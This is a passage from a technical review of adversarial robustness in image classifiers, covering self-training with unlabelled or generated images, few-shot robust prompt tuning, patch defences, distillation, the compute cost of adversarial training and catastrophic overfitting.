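The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows how much this can save. In the worked case, one labelled example gave 99.1% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy took about 107. Suppose the learner has one labelled example and many unlabelled ones. The classifier trained on the single example gives the right pseudo-label 99.1% of the time. The learner then averages the unlabelled examples, after reversing the sign of those with pseudo-label $-1$. A wrong pseudo-label subtracts the signal instead of adding it, so if a share $e$ of them is wrong, the signal in the average shrinks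 by a factor of $1-2e$ while the noise stays the same. Making up for this multiplies the number of examples needed by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

With $e$ = 0.9%, the factor is 1.04, so one label and about 111 unlabelled examples are as useful as 107 labelled ones. If a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the factor would be 9.

Carmon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their guarantee for learning with unlabelled data requires 72 times as many examples as their guarantee for labelled data, partly because it must hold even when the first classifier is often wrong. They also consider unlabelled data that are partly irrelevant. If half of the unlabelled examples in the worked case were pure noise, the learner would need about 444 examples, 222 of them relevant.

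Pseudo-label errors do little harm in the Gaussian model because they affect only one direction out of a million. On photographs, the errors are likely to be systematic. If the model that assigns the pseudo-labels mistakes deer in tall grass for horses, it will mislabel every such image, and the robust model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

### What it gained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

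For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They trained a Wide ResNet and attacked it at 8/255 with a version of PGD tuned against their own model.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
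| Standard self-training | the same 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy, but they made the model robust only when it was trained adversarially. In a separate experiment with a certification method, the accuracy that Carmon and colleagues could prove for perturbations of up to 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, so a weak attack in the evaluation can't explain the whole benefit.

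Their SVHN experiment measures how much the true labels add. SVHN has a main training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000. At 4/255, training on the main set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gave 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels gave 86.4%. The extra images therefore provided about 96% of the gain without their true labels.

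Neither comparison involves a shortage of labels, since even the smaller SVHN set has thousands per class. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) comes closer by keeping the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and treating other training images as unlabelled. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points over training on the 4,000 labelled ones alone, which is more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

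Carmon and colleagues also tested robust self-training with only 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With the selected Tiny Images added, it beat ordinary adversarial training with all 50,000 labels. This overstates what 8,000 labels can do, because Carmon and colleagues had used the full labelled set to train the classifier that selected the images. They needed this classifier because most of Tiny Images shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Someone with only 8,000 labels would have had to select images with a weaker classifier.

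Selection matters because less relevant images help less. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranked Tiny Images by how confidently a standard classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. Using the top 500,000 images instead of the top 200,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but lower-ranked images are less likely to belong to any of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues still saw noticeable gains when only half of the unlabelled images were relevant.

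### The gain with fewer labels

Raghunathan and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 50,000 down to 5,000 and used the same 500,000 unlabelled Tiny Images throughout. Robust self-training raised robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training by about 5 points on the larger labelled sets and about 15 points on the smaller ones. The gain in clean accuracy was also about three times as large on the smaller sets. They gave the unlabelled images less weight when there were fewer labels, because the pseudo-labels were less accurate.

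With all 50,000 labels, the results were as follows. Standard training on the same labelled images gave 94.63% clean accuracy.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial → robust self-training | Robust accuracy, adversarial → robust self-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% → 95.58% | 85.59% → 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 92.69% → 95.15% | 77.87% → 83.50% |

At both budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than the standard model, in line with their proof that it never raises clean error in noiseless linear regression. However, the standard model had not seen the unlabelled images. In a separate comparison at 8/255 with a larger network, both methods used those images, and robust self-training with PGD reached 91.8% clean accuracy, 4.6 points below the 96.4% reached by standard self-training.

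The experiment is good evidence that unlabelled images help more when labels are scarcer, but only down to 500 labels per class and at small budgets. The choice of Tiny Images again depended on the full labelled set. With 50 labels per class, the first model might be too inaccurate to label the unlabelled images well, and the gain could start to shrink.

### Augmented and generated images

Researchers without unlabelled images can try to make more images from the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues tested Cutout and AutoAugment, a method that changes the colours and geometry of images. Both raised clean accuracy in standard training, but neither noticeably improved adversarial training on the labelled set.

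Generative models produce new images. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) distinguishes two ways of labelling these images. A conditional generator produces an image of a requested class, which serves as its label. An unconditional generator produces images of any class, and a classifier trained on the real images then assigns pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training.

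*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compared adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with zero, 100,000 and one million generated images. Without generated images, the training loss fell almost to zero in the last few epochs. With more generated images, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, which narrowed the generalisation gap. But adding images did not always help, because a network of fixed size could not make use of all of them.

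Even crude generated images can help. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew new images from it. Mixing these samples with the real images improved robust accuracy.

It isn't obvious why this works, since a generator trained on CIFAR-10 uses only images that the classifier could also have used. It wouldn't work in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. A generator fitted to 50 labelled examples would centre its two classes on the average $w$ of those examples and on $-w$. Averaging a million of its samples would produce $w$ again, and robust accuracy would stay at 0.01%. Their lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first.

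On photographs, the benefit must come from something else. The generator's architecture may suit images in ways the classifier's doesn't, letting it produce plausible images between the real ones. A large stream of new images also makes it harder for the classifier to memorise its training set, which is consistent with the fall in training accuracy. A generator pretrained on other photographs would also add new information.

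### What if the generator has only 500 images?

The CIFAR-10 results depend on a generator trained on all 50,000 training images, so they don't show whether generated data would help if only 500 images were available to train both the generator and the classifier. Training a classifier on 500 real images plus samples from the usual CIFAR-10 generator wouldn't test this, because the samples would contain information from the other 49,500 images.

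*GenFormer* (2024) shows how large this effect can be, although only for clean error. It trained classifiers on 5% to 50% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and added images from a diffusion model. The diffusion model had learned from either the whole dataset or only the classifier's subset, and its images helped significantly more when it had learned from the whole dataset. A classifier trained only on those images had a clean error of 60.7%, compared with 61.5% for one trained on half of the real images and 50.3% for one trained on all of them.

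Estimates of how many images a generator needs differ. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) found that generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, usually overfit and fail when data are scarce, but that augmenting the images during training gave good results with a few thousand. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put the requirement at around 10,000 images, even when starting from a pretrained generator. Neither figure measures robust accuracy. None of the papers discussed here trains a generator on a few hundred images and then measures the robust accuracy of a classifier trained on its output, so the benefit in that case is unknown.

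### Using less of the extra data

Large sets of extra images make adversarial training slow. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses sets of 1, 20 and 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, note that training with extra data also usually takes two to four times as many epochs to converge.

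They asked whether a well-chosen subset of the extra images would be enough. Their simplest method picks the images on which a model is least confident. Their best method clusters the images by the model's internal features, using k-means, and favours those in the most uncertain region. Both also keep some images far from the decision boundary to avoid overfitting to the difficult ones. This seems wise, since Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training on only the hardest images fails.

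On SVHN, training with a tenth of the generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as training with the full set, in about a quarter of the total running time. Across their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues needed only a fifth to a tenth as much extra data for nearly the same robustness. Selecting images requires a large pool to select from, which their other approach avoids by fine-tuning a diffusion model to produce images near the boundary directly. Both approaches reduce the amount of extra data needed but not the number of labels.

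### Starting from a pretrained model

A model pretrained on other images already has useful features, so it has less to learn from the labelled set. But standard pretraining alone does not make adversarial training safe. Clarysse and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet for their Waterbirds experiments, and adversarial training on 20 images still raised its robust error under directed attacks.

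Pretraining can also be adversarial. Carmon and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 model that another group had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 87.1% and its robust accuracy 57.4%, both between those of TRADES and robust self-training. A stronger attack with 1,000 restarts lowered robust accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

Leaving the pretrained model unchanged and training only a small classifier on its features takes less compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) did this with off-the-shelf diffusion models. The classifiers were somewhat robust without full adversarial training, but they had lower clean and robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks.

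### One, four or sixteen images per class

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tested how much a few labelled images help when the pretrained model is already robust. They used a version of CLIP that had been adversarially fine-tuned with a method called TeCoA. CLIP itself was trained on about 400 million images with accompanying text. It turns an image and sentences such as "a photo of a dog" into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose sentence best matches the image.

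Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) replaces the words around the class name with a few trainable vectors and fits them to attacked images, rather than changing the whole network. The ADAPT method also constrains the learned prompt to stay close to the handwritten one and to differ from "decoy" prompts, which it trains to classify the attacked images using patterns unrelated to the meaning of the class name.

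The table gives averages over 11 datasets at 4/255, under PGD with 100 steps. The values for 4 and 16 images are approximate.

| Images per class | APT, clean | APT, robust | ADAPT, clean | ADAPT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 33.7% | 10.8% | 33.7% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 33.2% | 11.8% | 38.1% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 43% | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| 16 | 51% | 20% | 52% | 21% |

One image per class adds only one or two points of robust accuracy. Sixteen images per class roughly double robust accuracy, but the model still fails on about four in five attacked images. Sixteen images per class is not always a small dataset, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and would need 16,000 labelled images.

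Results varied widely between tasks. Before tuning, robust accuracy was 43.6% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but 0.4% on a dataset of aircraft types. Clean accuracy on the aircraft was only 7.2%, so the pretrained model was little help there.

The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the tuning method. A related test on 10 of the datasets used 16 images per class for tuning. APT and ADAPT had almost the same robust accuracy on those classes, 26.2% and 26.3%. With a larger CLIP model, they reached 59.9% and 61.2%. The two CLIP models may differ in more than size, but it clearly makes sense for a user with few labels to compare pretrained models before comparing tuning methods.

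Tuning on some classes can damage robustness on others. Chen and colleagues tuned the model on half of each dataset's classes and tested it on the rest. Without tuning, clean and robust accuracy on the unseen classes averaged 42.2% and 16.1%. APT lowered them to 30.1% and 11.0%, and ADAPT to 39.0% and 15.7%. Most of ADAPT's advantage over APT depended on staying close to the handwritten prompt. Without that constraint, its robust accuracy on unseen classes fell to 12.5%. Only a version that also tunes the image side improved on the untuned model's robust accuracy, reaching 17.8%, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

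These accuracies somewhat overstate robustness. An attack designed against ADAPT, which used the decoy prompts to choose its targets, reduced robust accuracy on the tuned classes from 27.5% to 23.6%. The few-shot test also doesn't include a comparison with standard prompt tuning, so it shows that adversarial tuning improves on no tuning, but not that it beats tuning on the same images without an attack.

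### Detecting cars with 780 labelled images

In some tasks, a defender has only a few hundred labelled images and a pretrained model that isn't robust. *ARMOR* studies such a case, in which a detector finds cars in images from a camera above a street. The attacker puts a printed pattern on a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. Wang and colleagues had 843 labelled images from one video feed, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Their detector, YOLOv3, had been pretrained on other images, including aerial pictures of cars.

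ARMOR avoids adversarial training. It puts patches of random pixels on the cars and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes around them. Training has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Train on images with random patches and black backgrounds.
3. Mix the ordinary backgrounds back in, so that the detector doesn't learn to report everything that isn't black as a car.

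The main results measure the detector's average confidence that a car is present, not its accuracy. A detector normally reports a car when this confidence is above 0.5. Each row adds something to the row above. Ordinary fine-tuning here includes simulated weather.

| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch designed against this model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.14 |
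| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| + black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| + mixed phase (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came with the black backgrounds, which leave fewer accidental patterns to learn, and only a small part came from the random patches. This fits the linear example of Clarysse and colleagues, where such patterns caused the harm. The method requires someone to draw a box around each car, but a detector needs these boxes anyway.

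ARMOR also did better with printed patches on real cars, averaging a confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the strongest of several attacks designed against it lowered its confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. The test images also came from the same street as the training images, so the main result may not hold at another site without new labels. ARMOR had a similar advantage in a second experiment, on 541 drone images of a car park.

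The study provides little evidence about adversarial training itself. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting, but they give no numbers. It could have failed because of the small dataset, the detector or poor tuning.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Another way to use an existing robust model is adversarial distillation. A robust model, the teacher, assigns probabilities $q_k$ to the classes for each training image. The new model, the student, learns to give the same probabilities when the image is under attack. A typical loss is

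$$-\sum_k q_k \log p(k \mid x + \delta)$$

where $p$ is the student's probability. With an ordinary label, one $q_k$ would be 1 and the rest 0. A teacher's probabilities can also show which images are ambiguous.

The most robust teacher often doesn't produce the most robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* attributes this to training images that the student can't classify robustly. The researchers trained 60 networks of each of several architectures on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack, even at their most robust checkpoints. For a larger Wide ResNet, the number was 1,559. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so bad labels can't explain most of the errors.

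The harm comes from a teacher that is confident about images the student can't learn. In a two-class task, a student with no useful robust feature for an image gives each class 50%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for the true class is $p - q$, where $p$ is the student's probability for that class and $q$ is the teacher's.

- If the teacher gives the true class 99%, the gradient is 0.50 − 0.99 = −0.49. Training keeps pushing the score up, and the student can raise it only by memorising noise in that particular image.
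- If the teacher also gives the true class 50%, the gradient is zero, and the student has no reason to memorise anything.

The paper proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, the first kind of teacher leads to a robust test error of about one half, while the second leads to an error close to zero. In that model, the student cannot represent one of the robust features. Real networks are unlikely to be so limited, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

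The entropy of a teacher's predictions measures its uncertainty on the unlearnable images. Entropy is 0 if the teacher is certain and 2.30 if it gives all ten classes equal probability. The comparison below averages the results of five distillation methods on CIFAR-10.

| Teacher's entropy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Fall from best to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
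| 0.06 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.88 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The teachers differ in architecture and training as well as entropy, so this pair alone is weak evidence that entropy matters. But across a larger collection of public models, students also did better when the teacher had higher entropy on these images, and worse when the teacher was more robust. When up to 20% of the learnable training images were replaced with unlearnable ones, robust test accuracy fell with the confident teacher but stayed stable with the uncertain one.

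To choose a teacher, one can train a single reference model adversarially, collect the training images it gets wrong at its best checkpoint, and pick the teacher with the highest average entropy on those images. For someone with few labels, finding any robust teacher for the same classes is harder than choosing between teachers. In the same study, using the network's own best checkpoint as the teacher reduced robust overfitting, while using a late, overfitted checkpoint made it worse. These experiments used full-size datasets, and a small dataset may not produce a checkpoint good enough to teach from.

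### What each route needs

The right choice depends mostly on what is available besides the labels.

| Route | What it needs | Smallest labelled set in the robustness tests above |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | unlabelled images of the same classes, and a fairly accurate standard model | 4,000 images |
| Generated images | a generator that has learned these classes from enough images | 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 |
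| Adversarial prompt tuning | a robust vision-language model that already recognises the classes | 1 image per class |
| Random patches and black backgrounds | a pretrained detector and a box around each object | 780 images or fewer |
| Adversarial distillation | a robust teacher for the same classes, uncertain where the student is weak | 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 |

The best evidence that extra images can replace labels comes from robust self-training. The standard model's clean accuracy on held-out data shows roughly how many pseudo-labels will be wrong, so it is worth measuring before collecting hundreds of thousands of images. If that accuracy is low, getting more labels or a better pretrained model should come first. A generator makes most sense when it was trained on many more images than the classifier has labels for.

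Unlabelled images might also prevent the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found with directed attacks. In their linear example with 50 labelled points and a strong signal, the standard classifier makes almost no clean errors, so its pseudo-labels would be nearly perfect. With 5,000 unlabelled points in 1,000 dimensions, adversarial training would then find the true signal. None of the self-training experiments above tests this on images with an attack that hides the object. A fair comparison would train the standard model on the same pseudo-labelled images.

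## What is lost when compute is scarce?

Extra images can make up for missing labels, but they also lengthen training, and an adversarial update already takes several times as much compute as a standard one. Most of that compute goes into the attack. The usual ways to save compute are to weaken the attack or attack fewer images. At best this lowers accuracy by a point or two, but it can also leave a network with no robust accuracy.

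### The cost of one update

Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass runs the network once on a batch of images. Computing the gradients for a weight update takes about as much compute as two more forward passes, so a standard update takes about three in total. An attack step needs only the gradient for the image, which takes about one, so each step takes about two including its own forward pass.

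| Update | Attack | Weight update | Total | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Ten-step PGD | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Ten-step PGD with TRADES | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9 |

Bartoldson and colleagues give the totals for standard training and TRADES, and the other two can be calculated the same way. TRADES takes more compute because it also runs the clean images through the network and trains on both the clean and adversarial versions.

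Measured times differ less than these counts. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports training times for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. Standard training took 0.57 hours, single-step training from a random start 0.86, ten-step PGD 2.34 and TRADES 3.50.

### Reusing gradients and taking one step

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to compute the image gradient that moves the alteration one step, so the attack adds almost no compute to the pass. This method, called free training, repeats each batch several times so that the attack builds up. With eight repeats per batch and an eighth as many epochs, it uses about as much compute as standard training. The drawback is that each attack step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update.

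*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to single-step attacks. Its attack starts from a random alteration within the perturbation budget, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the budget. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws its noise from a wider range than the budget and skips the clipping.

In You and Lee's comparison, free training took 0.3 hours and reached 41.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The random start reached 43.3%, N-FGSM 45.2%, and ten-step PGD 48.3%. Free training took about an eighth of the time PGD did, but its robust accuracy was about seven points lower.

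### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save compute is to keep the ten-step attack but use it on fewer images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. They choose which images to attack at random but favour those with a small margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. An image with a margin of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 5. For the first two epochs, when margins mean little, every image has the same chance.

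| Images attacked (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| A quarter, small margins favoured | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| A quarter, chosen at random | 71.3% | 30.2% |

Training time fell by 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, though Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction. By the accounting above, it should have fallen by more than half, so much of the time must have been spent on steps that the accounting leaves out.

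The robustness result needs confirmation with a stronger attack, because a network with standard training kept 11.6% accuracy in the same test, and such networks usually fall to zero. It also needs a better baseline, because ordinary PGD training reaches well over 40% elsewhere. The choice of images is also open to doubt, because in *Robust Alignment* the images nearest the boundary needed the attack least.

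### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero while robustness to the single-step attack stays high or even rises. This happens much faster than robust overfitting.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 45% to 0.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD in a single epoch. In a second run with more frequent measurements, most of the drop happened within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, going from 73% to 80% in one 100-batch interval while PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%.

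The collapse happens when the loss becomes strongly curved within the budget, so FGSM's single long step no longer finds the worst point. Suppose there are two classes and the attack moves an image by $t$ brightness levels in the FGSM direction, with a budget of 8. The table compares a straight loss, $0.3 + 0.1t$, with a curved one, $0.3 + 0.6t - 0.075t^2$. The model misclassifies the image when the loss is above 0.69.

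| Size of the step, t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Curved loss | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With the straight loss, FGSM reaches the worst point, and training then lowers the loss there. With the curved loss, FGSM steps over the hump to a point where the loss is as low as on the clean image. PGD with steps of 2 stops at the top of the hump, where the network's answer is wrong. FGSM training doesn't include that point, so nothing in the objective flattens the hump. The network is in effect training on harmless images, which explains why its clean accuracy improves.

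In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a real network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with attacks that are always the same size.

A one-step attack can also move in the wrong direction. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Training with a one-step attack gave 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for a 20-step attack. When they tested points between the clean image and the one-step attack image, accuracy never fell below 69%. The one-step attack had picked the wrong pixels, so changing the step size could not help.

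Pan describes the same event in terms of the weights. Moving in a straight line from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to undo the change. Wei and colleagues found that their score for features shared between classes also fell, to 2.1, well below its level after ordinary robust overfitting.

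### Signs of a coming collapse

Training loss and accuracy under FGSM or a short multi-step attack give no useful warning that a network is vulnerable to stronger attacks. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD. Testing with ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch is a sensible minimum. FGSM accuracy is a bad sign, however, when it exceeds clean accuracy.

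Comparing two gradients gives an earlier warning. If the loss is nearly straight, the gradients at the start and end of the attack point the same way, and the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. In the toy example, the slope goes from +0.6 to −0.6, so the gradients point in opposite directions. Teymourian and colleagues call this cosine PertAlign. It requires almost no extra computation because training already computes the first gradient for the attack and the second for the weight update. In their run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

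Pan used a related measure, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Each epoch has 383 batches, so checking once per epoch can miss the drop.

With 500 images, 200 batches of 128 would last 50 epochs, so checking once per epoch would be often enough if the collapse takes a similar number of updates. But all these measurements come from full-size training sets, and the collapse might take fewer or more updates with a few hundred images.

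### Remedies and their cost

The simplest single-step method may be enough when the perturbation budget is small, but it can fail when the budget is large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares single-step methods on a Wide ResNet. At 2/255, plain FGSM training reached 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, the second-best result. At 12/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both fell to 0%, while N-FGSM kept 30.2%. The paper's own method, which changes the norm used in the attack instead of adding noise, kept 32.1%.

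*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods at 8/255, using the same network, schedule and data for all of them. The table shows some of its results under AutoAttack, together with Pan's later method. Times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Minutes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 33 | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| Random start | 32 | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.8% | 24.9% |
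| GradAlign (penalises gradients that disagree) | 94 | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| NuAT (penalises changes in the scores) | 49 | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| LIET (removes label information) | 43 | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| Pan's method with resets | 63 | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 116 | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 117 | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. This preserves a usable network from before a collapse, but one that has had little training. FGSM with a random start is unreliable, as its CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs.

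Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The fair comparison is with the last row, which uses averaged weights, as the single-step methods do. Compared with that row, LIET is half a point lower in robust accuracy and 1.7 points lower in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but takes 37% of the time. Pan helped to develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

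Pan's method penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. It also keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to this average when PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none did with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

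Small changes to the threshold can greatly reduce robustness. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% robust accuracy and a threshold of 10 led to 7.9%, because the later reset used an average that had already degraded. Resets can't fix plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too. They would also be hard to use with 100 held-out images. A full collapse from 45% to zero would still be obvious, but two equally robust checkpoints that disagree on 15% of images would often differ by 4 points or more by chance.

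SORA changes the size of the attack instead. It draws a random step size for every pixel value and lowers the upper limit when the gradients no longer align. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented collapse across their datasets and networks with the same settings throughout. This matters because tuning can use up the time a fast method saves.

You and Lee replace the training loss with an upper bound on it. If the attack changes the scores by $\Delta$, the bound is

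$$L(x) + \Delta\cdot\nabla L(x) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

where $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores. Minimising it discourages large changes in the scores. It raised N-FGSM from 45.2% to 47.0% under AutoAttack, and training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. But it lowered the random-start method from 43.3% to 38.5%, so it is not a safe addition to every method.

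### What more compute can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far robust accuracy could rise with more compute. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing nearly every image only once. They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the FID, which measures how much the generated images differ from real ones and would be zero for perfect images. $L$ is the TRADES loss with β = 5, and robust accuracy is roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$.

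Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, with an FID of about 1.7. The three terms come to about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, which predicts an accuracy of about 74%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. As of April 2026, this 2024 result was still the highest on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The last term doesn't shrink with more parameters or more images, so the formula levels off at about 84% with images of this quality and about 90% with perfect images. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted puts the limit for perfect images nearer 87%, so the exact plateau is uncertain.

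Under the formula, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good, so ten times as much compute should go into roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. When the images are poor, more of the compute should go into the model. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%.

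Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute used for their best network, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 some 3,000 years. They therefore conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

### Images that also fool people

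The predicted plateau might have been a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues compared it with human accuracy. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The people scored on average 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the clean versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

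An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

Excluding the invalid images raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for the people. The network's figure is slightly too high because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. The labellers also worked on the project, which could have biased them, but bias is unlikely to explain clear pictures of the wrong animal.

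### A second estimate of the returns

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 320 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and used either no generated images or one million. The best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%.

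Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of a little over two points from ten times the compute of their best network, so the two estimates are fairly close. Part of the difference may come from data, since Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images and found considerably better returns with generated images than without.

They also had trouble reproducing an earlier result, getting 59.92% instead of the published 63.58% with what should have been the same set-up. That gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so details of the training set-up can matter more than scale.

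### Training with a small budget

Neither study tested training on only a few hundred labelled images. Both used CIFAR-10 and Wide ResNets, and the smallest dataset behind Bartoldson and colleagues' formula had five million images. For 50,000 perfect images and a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of 18%. Pan and Yao's networks reach about 50% because they are trained on each image 100 times. A small project can't use the formula to work out how many images it needs, and the formula's recommended split of compute assumes that more images are available.

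When data are limited, the training method deserves more attention than the size of the network. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference when training without generated images. When generated images were added, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

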